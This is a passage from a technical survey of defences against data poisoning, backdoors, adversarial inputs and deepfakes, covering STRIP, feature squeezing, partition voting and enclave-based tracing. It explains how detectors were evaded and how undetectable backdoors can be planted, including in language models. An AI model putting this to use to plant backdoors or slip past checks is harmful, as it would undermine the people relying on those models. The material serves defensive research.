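### Blending the input with clean images

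Most triggers are designed to work on any image, and Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, use this to find them. If a defender blends a clean stop sign with a picture of another road sign, the model's prediction usually becomes less certain. If the stop sign has a yellow square, the square still shows through, and the model still predicts "speed limit" with high confidence. The method works like this:

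1. Pick N clean images at random from a small trusted collection. The main tests used 100.
2. Blend each of them with a copy of the input.
3. Run the model on every blended copy and measure the entropy of its prediction, which is high when the probabilities are spread over several classes.
4. Average the entropies, and flag the input if the average is below a threshold.

If y_ni is the probability that the model gives to class i for copy n, the average is

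H = −(1/N) × the sum of y_ni log₂ y_ni over all copies and classes.

With two classes, the entropy of one prediction runs from 0 (certain) to 1 (evenly split). Here is an example with three copies, where each pair of numbers gives the probabilities of "stop" and "speed limit":

| Copy | Clean stop sign | Entropy | Stop sign with square | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.01, 0.99 | 0.08 |
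| 2 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.01, 0.99 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.01, 0.99 | 0.08 |
| Average | | 0.87 | | 0.08 |

The formula measures how uncertain the model is about each copy, not whether its answers differ between copies. If the model confidently gave a different answer for every copy of a clean image, H would be close to zero and STRIP would wrongly flag the image.

The defender sets the threshold using only clean images, for example so that 1% of them fall below it. At that false-positive rate, STRIP missed none of the triggered images on CIFAR-10 or the German traffic signs. On handwritten digits, it missed none of the images with a heart-shaped trigger but 1.85% of those with a small square. If one input in 10,000 has a trigger, about 99 in 100 alarms are false even at a 1% false-positive rate.

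STRIP needs only the model's outputs, so it suits someone who has downloaded a model and cannot see its training data. But checking an input with 100 blended copies takes 100 extra predictions. In one traffic-sign test, ten copies were enough. The check added 6.1 milliseconds to the usual 4.6, so each answer took about 2.3 times as long.

The method does not work well against source-specific triggers. Gao and colleagues planted one that worked on 98% of images from seven CIFAR-10 classes but on fewer than 20% of ships and trucks. Clean and triggered images still differed in entropy, but a defender would have needed examples of the trigger to choose a good threshold.

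They also tested an adaptive attack on STRIP, which added blended copies of poisoned images to the training data with random labels. This made the model uncertain about blended images even when they contained the trigger, so entropy no longer separated triggered images from clean ones. The trigger still worked on 99.95% of unblended images. The attack was still detectable because it raised the entropy of clean images above 3.0, close to the maximum of 3.3 for ten classes. A defender who noticed this could reject the whole model, but could not use STRIP to pick out the bad inputs.

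### Simplifying, reconstructing and measuring distance

Altered inputs often rely on many small, precise changes, so removing fine detail may undo the attack. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) compare the model's prediction for an image with its prediction for a simplified version. They simplify the image by reducing the number of colours or smoothing each pixel using others in the image. For handwritten digits, they round every pixel to black or white. If an attacker raises a pixel's brightness from 0.1 to 0.4, it still rounds to black and the change disappears.

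If g(x) is the list of class probabilities for image x, the score is

‖g(x) − g(x_squeezed)‖₁,

the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists. Suppose the model gives an altered stop sign probabilities of 0.1 for "stop" and 0.9 for "speed limit", and smoothing changes them to 0.8 and 0.2. The score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4, out of a maximum of 2. A clean sign that goes from 0.95 and 0.05 to 0.90 and 0.10 scores only 0.1.

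Xu and colleagues used the highest score from several kinds of simplification. With a false-positive rate of around 5%, their detector caught 98% of successful attacks on handwritten digits and about 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Detection rates varied widely between attacks. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught every image from one sophisticated attack but only 21% of those from a simple one that changes every pixel by the same amount.

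MagNet, the system that Meng and Chen (2017) describe in *MagNet*, uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. The autoencoder trains only on clean images, so it should rebuild ordinary images well and unusual ones badly. The reconstruction error is

E(x) = ‖x − ae(x)‖,

where ae(x) is the rebuilt image. The defender sets the threshold on clean images, as with STRIP. A second check compares the classifier's predictions before and after rebuilding, which is close to feature squeezing. If an image passes, the classifier receives the rebuilt version, from which the autoencoder may have removed small alterations.

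A third approach looks at the representation f(x) inside the network. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, a paper from 2018, measures the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class centre. In that paper's method, μ_c is the average representation of class c and Σ is the covariance within classes. The squared distance is

the smallest value, over all classes c, of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c).

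Like the whitening in SPECTRE, this distance accounts for how much clean data vary in each direction. Suppose the nearest centre is (0, 0), and clean examples have a variance of 4 in the first coordinate and 0.25 in the second, with no correlation. The representations (2, 0) and (0, 2) are equally far from the centre in a straight line, but the first has a squared distance of 4/4 = 1, which is ordinary, while the second has a squared distance of 4/0.25 = 16, which is suspicious. The full method combines distances from several layers. It can also flag unfamiliar inputs that nobody has tampered with.

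The calculation assumes that the representations of each class roughly follow a normal distribution. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) offers some support for this, noting that assigning each input to the nearest class centre classifies images about as well as the network's usual output does.

### The 2017 re-test

An attacker who knows the detector can search for an image that both fools the classifier and passes the check. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tried this on ten detectors from seven papers and defeated all of them, using a separate attack objective for each. Their attacks avoided the differences between altered and natural images that these detectors relied on, though earlier researchers had believed that some difference was unavoidable.

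*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reports that Sharma and Chen broke feature squeezing, which was not among the ten, with a stronger attack in 2018. Meng and Chen had already found a similar weakness in MagNet. It kept accuracy above 99% on handwritten digits for nine of ten attacks when the attacker did not know about the defence, but every altered image got past the rebuilding step when the attacker knew the autoencoder. Choosing an autoencoder at random from a collection raised accuracy from 0 to 80%, provided the attacker could not predict the choice.

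After the re-test, Carlini and Wagner recommended evaluating detectors with strong attacks, testing them on more than simple handwritten digits, and reporting both true- and false-positive rates. Their results also showed that detectors should be tested against an attacker who knows the detector. The high detection rates for feature squeezing came from attacks that were not designed to evade it. A later proof linking detection to classification suggests that detecting altered inputs may be nearly as hard as classifying them correctly.

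### Deepfakes from new generators

Fake images also change when nobody is trying to evade a particular detector, because companies keep releasing new image generators, which leave different traces from the old ones. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AIGI-26*, tested 15 published detectors on images from 26 generators released in 2025 and 2026, mixed with an equal number of real images. Accuracy ranged from 38.8 to 55.4%, where guessing would score 50%. Three detectors caught at most 0.2% of the fakes.

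The researchers then retrained the detectors on 12,660 of the new images and tested them on the remaining 240,540 and on two other recent collections. The table gives the accuracy of some of the detectors in per cent. MAFDNet is Ding and colleagues' own detector.

| Detector | As published | Retrained, same collection | Retrained, DailyBench | Retrained, Treasure-37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNND | 52.8 | 84.8 | 66.1 | 68.0 |
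| AIDE | 49.7 | 87.1 | 52.3 | 64.1 |
| LTD | 50.0 | 87.1 | 51.9 | 66.3 |
| MAFDNet | – | 88.5 | 69.8 | 68.3 |

Retraining helped a great deal on images from the same collection and much less on images from other collections. Both new fakes and real images caused difficulty. On DailyBench, the retrained LTD caught 94% of the fakes but also flagged 90% of the real images. It had probably learned features of the real images in its training set that other real images lack.

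Image processing can also hide evidence that an image is fake. *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (Pirogov and Artemev, 2025) tested detectors on more than 500,000 deepfake images. Fewer than half of the detectors had an AUC above 60%, where AUC is the probability that a detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random real image. Ordinary JPEG compression could reduce performance significantly. Speech detectors have similar trouble with new kinds of fakes and recording conditions, according to *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* (2025).

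Some newer detectors do better. *Deepfake Detection that Generalizes Across Benchmarks* (Yermakov, Cech and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector made by slightly adjusting a large pretrained image model, and reports strong results across 14 datasets from 2019 to 2025. It also reports that newer datasets were not always harder, and that it was important to train on real and fake versions of the same video, because otherwise a detector may learn irrelevant differences between the real and fake videos.

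Such differences can also make a benchmark too easy. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) notes that compression and image size revealed which images were generated in GenImage, a large benchmark of generated images. It also describes a test on deepfakes shared on social media in 2024. Open-source detectors lost roughly half their AUC, a drop that would bring even a perfect detector down to chance level, and no commercial system reached 90% accuracy.

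*Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou et al., 2026) reports an average AUC of 97.4% on 14 generators that the detector had not trained on. Several were older systems, such as DALL-E 2. The AUC was 94.9% on GPT-Image-1.5 and 90.7% on GPT-Image-2. AUC measures only how well a detector ranks images, so these figures do not show how many errors it would make at a fixed threshold.

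General-purpose AI models can also act as detectors. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 caught all 132 fake portraits in a test but correctly identified only 77.3% of the real ones. It scored 88.6% overall, compared with 85.2% for people. At these rates, if 1% of the portraits sent to an identity check were fake, only about 4% of those it flagged would be fake.

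### Signed capture

Another approach is to prove where a genuine photograph came from. Starling Lab's *Authenticated Camera Capture* describes cameras that compute a hash of each image and details such as the time, then sign the hash with a private key held in protected hardware. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if the image has since been changed. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *How it works* identifies Leica's M11-P as the first camera with this kind of signed record built in. The record follows C2PA, a shared standard for recording an image's origin and later edits.

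Unlike a deepfake detector, a signature check does not become less accurate when a new generator appears. But a valid signature proves only that someone used a particular key to sign this image and record, and that neither has changed since. Succinct, which makes a photo-signing tool, notes that a standard C2PA signature may identify only an organisation or platform. Tying a photograph to one device requires a key that cannot leave that device.

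Even then, the signature does not prove that the scene was real. Someone could point the camera at a screen showing a synthetic portrait, or stage an event and photograph it. A false caption can also mislead people about a genuine photograph. A missing signature does not show that an image is fake, since most existing photographs were never signed and editing software may remove a signature.

### Checks that the user cannot switch off

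A company that runs a model on its own servers can check every input. If it sends the model to users' computers instead, they might remove the checks. Hanzlik, Salem and colleagues (2018), in *MLCapsule*, address this by running the model in an enclave on the user's machine:

1. The user's computer starts the enclave, and the company checks its code by remote attestation.
2. The company sends the model's parameters in encrypted form, so that only the enclave can read them.
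3. The enclave stores them on the computer, encrypted with a key that other programs cannot obtain.
4. For each query, the enclave decrypts the parameters, checks the input and runs the model.

The user's data never leave the computer, and the user can inspect the enclave's code before sending it anything. But removing a check from that code would also remove the code's access to the parameters.

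Hanzlik and colleagues used the checks to limit queries and to stop users from copying the model or learning about its training data. They did not test checks for triggers, altered inputs or fakes, although the same design could include them. Limiting queries would also help against an attacker who keeps trying altered images until one passes. But the enclave saves its query count on the user's computer, so without extra protection the user could reset the count by restoring an old copy. STRIP does not have this problem, because it examines each input separately.

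Running time could be a greater obstacle. The image classifier VGG-16 took 1.145 seconds per image in the enclave and 0.736 seconds outside it. If predictions in the enclave ran one after another, checking an image with 100 blended copies and then classifying it there would take nearly two minutes, or about 13 seconds with ten copies.

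## What theory proves about detection

Unlike an experiment, which can only test a detector against known attacks, a proof can cover every possible attack. It does so only under stated assumptions, such as a limit on the amount of poison or on how widely the clean data vary. If an assumption is false, the guarantee no longer holds, so the assumptions deserve as much scrutiny as the result.

### A limit on the damage after filtering

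The sphere and slab filters, which Koh and colleagues later defeated on text data, came with a proof. Steinhardt and colleagues calculated the most damage that any attack could do once such a filter had removed the outliers. Let ε be the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones, and let θ be any fixed model. The average loss of the defender's model on new data is then at most about

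average loss of θ on the clean data + ε × highest loss of θ on any example the filter allows.

The defender's trained model has the lowest total loss on the data, so its total cannot exceed θ's. No loss is negative, so the model's loss on the clean data alone cannot exceed θ's total either. Each poisoned example that passes the filter adds at most the highest allowed loss to θ's total.

Suppose θ has an average loss of 0.04 on the clean data and a loss of at most 0.2 on anything the filter allows. With 30 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones, the limit is 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.10. Steinhardt and colleagues used a loss that is at least 1 for every misclassified example, so the model would get at most about 10% of inputs wrong. For this amount of poison, they calculated limits of 7% on the handwritten digits and 10% on the dogs and fish.

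The proof assumes that performance on clean training data carries over to new data, and that the filter discards few clean examples that matter. It covers simple models whose loss has no local minima worse than the global minimum, which excludes deep networks. The limits of 7% and 10% also assume that the filter knows the true class centres, so they do not apply to a filter that estimates the centres from poisoned data. Calculating the limit requires the clean data, so Steinhardt and colleagues recommend using the limit to compare filters at the design stage, not to certify a model in use.

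### Estimating an average from poisoned data

Robust statistics can estimate the centre of the data so that an attacker cannot move the estimate far, however many measurements each example has. A simple filter that removes examples too far from the average cannot guarantee this. Suppose each example has 10,000 independent measurements, each with a variance of 1. A typical clean example is about √10,000 = 100 away from the average, so the filter has to allow that distance. If 1% of the data is poison, all placed 100 away in the same direction, the average moves by 1. With a million measurements, the same share of poison could move it by 10.

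The poison is easy to notice in another way, because it raises the variance in that direction from 1 to about 100. In general, if a share ε of the data is poison at distance D in one direction, the average moves by εD and the variance grows by about εD². An attacker who can add no more than σ² to the variance without being noticed has to keep D below about σ/√ε. The average then moves by at most about

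ε × σ/√ε = σ√ε,

which does not depend on the number of measurements. With 1% poison and σ = 1, this is 0.1.

The survey *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) describes how filtering turns this into a method. One version, in *Robust Generalized Method of Moments* (2021), scores and removes examples in rounds, much as Sever does with gradients. Each round draws a random number between zero and the highest score and removes the examples that score at least that much. The filter stops once no direction has more variance than clean data could plausibly produce.

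With a suitable limit on the variance, each round removes on average at least as many poisoned examples as clean ones. In the earlier Sever example, the four clean examples scored 0, 0, 1 and 9, and the poisoned one scored 16. A random cut-off between 0 and 16 always removes the poisoned example. It removes the clean example that scored 9 with probability 9/16 and the one that scored 1 with probability 1/16, so on average it removes 0.625 clean examples along with the poisoned one.

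*Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) extended filtering to any clean data whose variance has a known limit in every direction, even if the data don't follow a normal distribution. But the guarantee is weaker in directions where clean data vary little. *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (2026) notes that the error, measured against the natural spread in each direction, can grow with √(εκ), where ε is the poisoned fraction and κ is the largest variance divided by the smallest. If κ is 100, 1% poison could move the average by about one standard deviation in the narrowest direction.

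The theorem's guarantee also covers only the average. Poisoned examples close to the clean data can remain in the dataset because they hardly change the average, but they might still create a backdoor. The spectral signatures method uses the same calculation to detect backdoors, but without this guarantee.

### Voting among models trained on separate data

Partition aggregation limits the effect of poisoned data without trying to detect it. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into k parts, trains one model on each part and has the models vote on every new input. A fixed formula assigns each example to a part using only the example's own content, which for images is the sum of the pixel values. An attacker who inserts an example therefore cannot move any other example to a different part, so each insertion affects only one model.

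Suppose 600 models vote "stop" and 400 vote "speed limit". Each poisoned example added to the training data can switch at most one vote, so it takes at least 100 to produce a tie, which a fixed order of the classes decides. The answer therefore withstands 99 added examples, or 100 if the tie goes to "stop", whatever the examples contain. It withstands only about half as many altered examples, because altering an example can move it from one part of the data to another, which affects two models.

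The drawback is that each model trains on very little data. The last column shows how many inserted or deleted images the method can provably withstand and still classify half of the test images correctly.

| Dataset | Parts | Images per part | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
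| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |

On CIFAR-10, the defender is protected against nine images out of 50,000 and gets 70% accuracy. For comparison, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, reached about 87% with a different network trained on the whole dataset. They point out that many useful features appear in only a few examples, so most of the models in a vote are trained without those examples.

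Accuracy drops much less if the attacker can change labels but not images. Each model can then learn from all the images without their labels, and use labels only from its own part of the data. With 1,000 parts, this version reached 89.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and withstood 392 changed labels.

The guarantee also covers backdoors, according to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), as long as the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data. A better voting scheme may not help much. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, partition aggregation with the most data-efficient learner is within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

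The number of changes withstood is only a lower limit, since a real attack might need far more. Finding the exact number can be impractical. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) proves that finding how many label changes it takes to alter one prediction is NP-complete even for linear classifiers, so no known method is fast on all large cases.

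*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends voting to language models. It calculates how many poisoned examples an attacker would need to make the model produce a particular harmful word or phrase, and reports guarantees for an agent's choice of software tools when 0.5% of the data is poisoned. Fine-tuning only part of each model made the system faster but weakened the guarantee.

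### When a backdoor looks like an ordinary feature

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that no method can detect backdoors in general without assumptions about the data or the attack. They pasted hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet and left the correct labels unchanged. The trained model then tended to classify other animals and objects as cats when they had a hat. Every altered photograph was plausible, and a dataset that nobody had tampered with could have contained the same pattern. Ordinary features can also act as triggers without an attacker. Adding a tennis ball to an ImageNet picture can make a model classify it as "tennis ball", and adding antlers to a CIFAR-10 picture makes "deer" more likely.

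Control engineering has a formal version of this argument. Engineers sometimes use recorded sensor readings to learn how a machine responds to commands, and an attacker may alter the recordings. *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* (2026) proves that any detector that accepts some clean dataset must also accept some poisoned one. Knowing the maximum number of corrupted sensors does not help. An extra assumption might help, such as that the attacker left a long enough stretch of the recording unaltered.

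These negative results apply to a detector that must work on any dataset and against any attack, so they are compatible with the guarantees for averages and votes. Robust estimation assumes a limit on the variance of the clean data, and voting works without identifying the poisoned examples.

Poison also has to be effective, which narrows the attacker's choices. Khaddaj and colleagues therefore assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature's strength as how much the model's output on examples with that feature changes when one more such example is added to the training set. Their calculation provably picks out exactly the poisoned examples if the strength estimates are accurate enough and the trigger is sufficiently stronger than every other feature with the same number of examples.

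Solving the problem exactly would take too long, so the researchers used an approximate search, which lacks the guarantee. To estimate strength, they trained 100,000 networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10 for each attack. In eight tests, removing the highest-scoring 10 or 20% of examples brought accuracy on triggered images to within one percentage point of accuracy on ordinary images. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by about 1.6 to 3.3 points.

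The assumption initially failed in one test with 5% poison. Random halves of the data contained so much poison that adding another poisoned example made no difference, so the measured strength was almost zero. Using 30% of the data in each subset solved the problem. On a clean dataset, the strongest feature would be a natural one, so the method would presumably discard good examples.

*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) also relies on the attack having an effect. It proves that if an attack is effective enough, two sets of plausible labels for the same input will have no label in common. A defender can test for this.

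Effective poisoning attacks are easier to detect on some datasets than on others. In *Pick your Poison* (2023), a backdoor attack using 4,000 poisoned ImageNet pictures succeeded 93% of the time and had a detectability of 0.96, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. With 100 pictures, the attack was hard to detect (0.57) but succeeded only 3% of the time. On CIFAR-10, however, five poisoned pictures were enough for a 69% success rate, with a detectability of 0.56.

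### Detecting altered inputs is nearly as hard as classifying them

Rejecting an altered image sounds easier than working out what it originally showed. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the two tasks are closely linked. Take a detector that either rejects or correctly classifies every image within a distance of 8 of a clean one. It gives a classifier that withstands changes of up to 4:

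1. Run the detector on the image, and use its label if it accepts the image.
2. If it rejects the image, search everything within a distance of 4 for an image it accepts, and use that image's label.

If an attacker has moved an image of a stop sign by at most 4, the search in step 2 will always find an acceptable image, because the original is within range. Any image it finds is at most 4 + 4 = 8 from the original, so the detector labels it correctly. The search would take far too long in practice, but the classifier needs no extra training data.

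This gives a way to check whether a detector's reported results are plausible. Tramèr applied it to 14 published detectors, and the results of 12 implied classifiers much more accurate under attack than any that existed. Feature squeezing's results on ImageNet implied a classifier with at least 67% accuracy under attack, when the best at the time had 54%. Another detector's results on CIFAR-10 implied at least 75%, when the best had 30%. The tests had probably used weak attacks, and later attacks broke many of the detectors.

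The proof does not rule out detection, since people classify slightly altered images without trouble. It also requires a true measure of distance between images, so it does not apply to stickers such as the yellow square, which researchers usually measure by area.

### Backdoors planted by a dishonest trainer

Some backdoors involve no bad data. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a tax authority that buys a model for spotting fraudulent returns. The seller has built in a backdoor that makes the model approve a return after a tiny change in how the address is written, such as "E 64th St." instead of "East 64th Street". Finding the right change requires a secret key, so the seller can charge tax evaders to find it for them.

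*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that undetectable backdoors are possible if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. One construction uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a key can produce. Someone who can only query the model has no efficient way to find an input on which it differs from a model without the backdoor. For certain kinds of model, even someone who can read every parameter has no efficient way to tell whether the backdoor is there.

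The attacker here is the trainer, who can use exactly the agreed data and training program and manipulate only the random numbers the program draws. Screening the data therefore doesn't help. Attesting the training code in an enclave would be enough only if the enclave also drew the random numbers from a source the trainer could not influence.

The 2022 constructions for models with readable parameters covered only networks with one hidden layer. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended the idea to a class of deep networks by changing only how the trainer generates the random first layer.

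An attacker who can only poison labels has much less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that if training on the attacker's examples teaches a model the rule for which inputs are triggers, the defender can learn that rule with the same training procedure and no more labelled examples than the attacker used. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor both worked and resisted reconstruction.

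But the defender needs examples of triggered inputs, and finding those may be the hardest part. The proof covers reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists, and it excludes poisoned inputs that the attacker has optimised.

### Catching or removing a backdoor at the moment of use

It may be possible to recognise a triggered input even when nobody can tell that the model has a backdoor. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who can change a model in any way, as long as it still gives the original answer on nearly all inputs. The backdoor must work for a randomly chosen trigger.

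The defender labels a small random sample of inputs with the suspect model, uses the labelled sample to predict the answer for the new input, and repeats this with fresh samples. If most predictions disagree with the suspect model's answer for the new input, the defender rejects it. If the backdoor changes the answer on one input in a million and each sample has 1,000 inputs, about 99.9% of samples contain no changed answer, so the backdoor cannot influence the predictions made from them.

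This works if the original task is simple enough to learn from samples that small. More flexible model classes need larger samples, which are more likely to include a changed answer. Christiano and colleagues also prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence works for every program of reasonable size. But for small decision trees with evenly distributed inputs, the check takes no longer than running the tree once.

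Goldwasser and colleagues go further and remove backdoors without looking for them. They illustrate this with a program that adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. Suppose n is 100 and the program gets 27 + 45 wrong. The user picks a random number, say 60, and asks for 27 + 60 and 45 − 60 instead. The program answers 87 and 85, and the user asks it to add those, which gives 72. All three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³), so repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result almost always gives the correct sum.

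The paper proves similar results for machine-learning models when the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or one of a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. The results hold however maliciously the model was built, as long as it is accurate on average. The assumptions about the correct answers would be hard to satisfy for photographs, because there is no known way to tell whether a picture shows a husky or a wolf by combining a model's answers on unrelated random pictures.

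## Training systems that trace poisoned data inside an enclave

Every detector described so far needs access to the training examples, their losses or their representations. If several hospitals pool their scans in an enclave, nobody can look at any of these. The encryption that stops the cloud operator from reading a hospital's scans also stops the other hospitals from noticing if a third of its diagnoses are wrong, whether the errors are accidental or deliberate. Gu and colleagues call this a conflict between keeping training data confidential and holding somebody accountable for what the model learns from them.

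A detector can still run inside the enclave, or the enclave can release data derived from the examples, such as their representations, that an investigator can use to find suspicious examples but not to reconstruct them.

### Systems that assume honest contributors

The earlier enclave systems for shared training kept the data secret but did not check it. Encryption stops an operator from reading an enclave's memory, but the operator may still see which parts of it a program uses, and that can depend on the data. For example, if a program looks up a different table for patients with cancer, the pattern reveals the diagnosis. *Oblivious Multi-Party Machine Learning on Trusted Processors* (Ohrimenko, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) presents versions of several learning methods that prevent this leak because their memory accesses do not depend on the data.

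*Chiron* (Hunt, Song and colleagues, 2018) describes a system for customers who rent a training service. It hides the customer's data from the service company and the company's model design from the customer. The customer cannot inspect the company's code, so a sandbox inside the enclave prevents that code from sending data out. The customer is expected to test the finished model on examples held back from training, but this would not reveal a backdoor or errors that the held-back examples share.

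Hynes, Cheng and Song (2018), in *Efficient Deep Learning on Multi-Source Private Data*, present Myelin, which trains one model on data from several providers and adds noise to limit what the model can reveal about any single example. They assume every provider supplies honest data and leave poisoning out of scope. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2021), in *Citadel*, process the data in one set of enclaves and update the model in another, to keep the data secret from the model's owner and the model secret from the data owners. They assume that participants are curious about each other's data but follow the procedure, because no participant has a reason to hinder the training.

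### What one dishonest contributor can do

Competitors who train a model together may well have a reason to poison the shared data. Hayes and Ohrimenko (2019), in *Contamination Attacks and Mitigation in Multi-Party Machine Learning*, give the example of banks that pool client records to train a model for judging mortgage applications. One bank alters some of its records so that applications from a particular group appear as refused. The shared model learns to associate the group with refusal, the other banks start refusing those clients, and the clients may go to the dishonest bank. The attacker does not need to insert a trigger, because people from the group apply anyway.

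In this set-up, a trusted server, such as an enclave, trains the shared model and releases it to a contributor only if it makes fewer errors on that contributor's validation data than a model trained on the contributor's data alone. The rule discourages contributors from sending useless data, but it did not stop the attack. The shared model was still more accurate in every test, so the victims would have received it.

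In the experiments, one of ten contributors was dishonest and altered 5% of the combined training data. On credit-card records, the model predicted that 23% of single men would default, up from 11%. On newsgroup posts, the attacker linked the word "Computer" to the topic of baseball, and the model classified 37% of posts containing the word as baseball, up from 0%.

Hayes and Ohrimenko tried three simple checks that an enclave could run:

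- Measuring precision separately for each class exposed the attacker's label when 10% of the training data was contaminated, but the signal faded with smaller amounts. With 20 newsgroup topics, ordinary variation between classes hid it.
- Comparing the distribution of each attribute between pairs of contributors worked when the attacker had altered more than 5% of its own records, but not at 1%. Honest banks with different kinds of customers would also fail this test.
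- Training on everyone else's data and testing on one contributor's made almost no distinction between attacker and victims when contaminated records made up 1 to 8% of the training set. It also takes an extra training run for each contributor.

They got better results from adversarial training, which adds a second network that tries to work out which contributor supplied a record from the first network's prediction. If only one bank's records link single men to default, a confident prediction of default for a single man suggests that the record came from that bank. The first network therefore trains to minimise

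its own classification loss − c × the second network's loss,

where c was 3 in these experiments. This pushes it to drop patterns that occur in only one contributor's data. Hayes and Ohrimenko prove that if the predictions carry no information about who supplied a record, they cannot depend on contamination that is specific to the attacker. Real training may not reach that point.

On a dataset for predicting people's level of education, the defence kept the attack's effect close to its level against a model trained only on a victim's data. It still reduced the effect when the attacker controlled seven of the ten contributors. When the researchers divided the records by occupation, so that honest contributors had different data, accuracy fell only from 71.5% to 70.9%.

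But the defence could discard useful knowledge if only one hospital treats a certain disease. It also does not identify the bad records or the contributor who sent them.

### How CalTrain traces a mistake

CalTrain, the system of Gu and colleagues, is designed to identify both. It works like this:

1. The contributors agree on the training program and the model's design. Each uses remote attestation to check that the enclave on the training server is running that program.
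2. Each contributor opens an encrypted connection to the enclave and sends it a secret key.
3. Each contributor encrypts its examples with its key and uploads them. The encryption method, AES-GCM, also produces a tag that only someone with the key can make. The enclave checks the tags and discards anything that somebody has altered on the way or that comes from an unregistered sender.
4. The enclave decrypts the examples, mixes those of different contributors and trains the network. It runs the first layers itself and leaves the rest to ordinary software outside.
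5. After training, another enclave runs every example through the finished network and stores a record of it.
6. Each contributor receives the model, with the first layers encrypted under that contributor's key.

The tags keep outsiders from adding poisoned data, but a registered contributor can still upload it. The stored records are meant for that case. Each contains the example's representation near the end of the network, its label, the name of its contributor and a hash of the original data.

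When the model makes a mistake, the user computes the representation of the misclassified input. The system then looks for the closest stored representations among training examples with the label that the model wrongly gave. Suppose that the model classifies a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, that the sign's representation is (0.6, 0.8), and that there are four records labelled "speed limit":

| Record | Contributor | Representation | Distance from the stop sign |
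|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | (1, 0) | 0.89 |
| 2 | A | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.63 |
| 3 | B | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.28 |
| 4 | B | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.36 |

The two closest records come from contributor B, who must now hand over those images. The investigators hash them and compare the results with the stored hashes, so B cannot substitute clean pictures. The other images remain secret.

### Dividing the network between inside and outside

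Gu and colleagues kept only the first layers of the network inside the enclave because SGX enclaves could not use graphics processors and had only 128 MB of protected memory. During training, the enclave passes the output of its last layer to software outside, which runs the remaining layers, computes the loss and sends back the gradients needed to update the first layers.

The output of an early layer can still look like the original image, so the division must not come too early. To choose where to divide the network, the researchers turned each layer's output into pictures and ran a separate image classifier on them. If the classifier's predictions for these pictures resemble its prediction for the original image, the layer still reveals the content. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical, and compared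 it with the divergence for a guess that gives every class the same probability.

Suppose a classifier with two classes gives the original image a probability of 0.9 of being a husky. An even guess, with 0.5 for each class, has a divergence of 0.37 from that result. If the classifier gives a layer's picture a probability of 0.8, the divergence is only 0.04, which is less than that of an even guess, so the layer reveals too much. If the probability is 0.3, the divergence is 0.79 and the picture passes. This is a demanding standard, though one classifier's failure to recognise a picture does not prove that nobody could recover the original image. In an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, some outputs of the first three layers revealed the image, so the researchers recommended keeping the first four layers inside the enclave. They repeated the check after each epoch because the layers change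 during training.

Models trained with and without the enclave reached the same accuracy on CIFAR-10, about 77% for a 10-layer network and 83% for an 18-layer one. This is expected, because the enclave changes only where the calculations happen. For these runs, the researchers enclosed only two layers, fewer than their own check required.

Training took 6% longer with two convolutional layers inside the enclave and 22% longer with all ten, which contain the 18-layer network's adjustable weights. With the recommended division of layers, it took 8.1% longer. The baseline seems to have been training on the same processor, so the figures do not measure how much slower CalTrain would be than training on a GPU.

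### The face-recognition test

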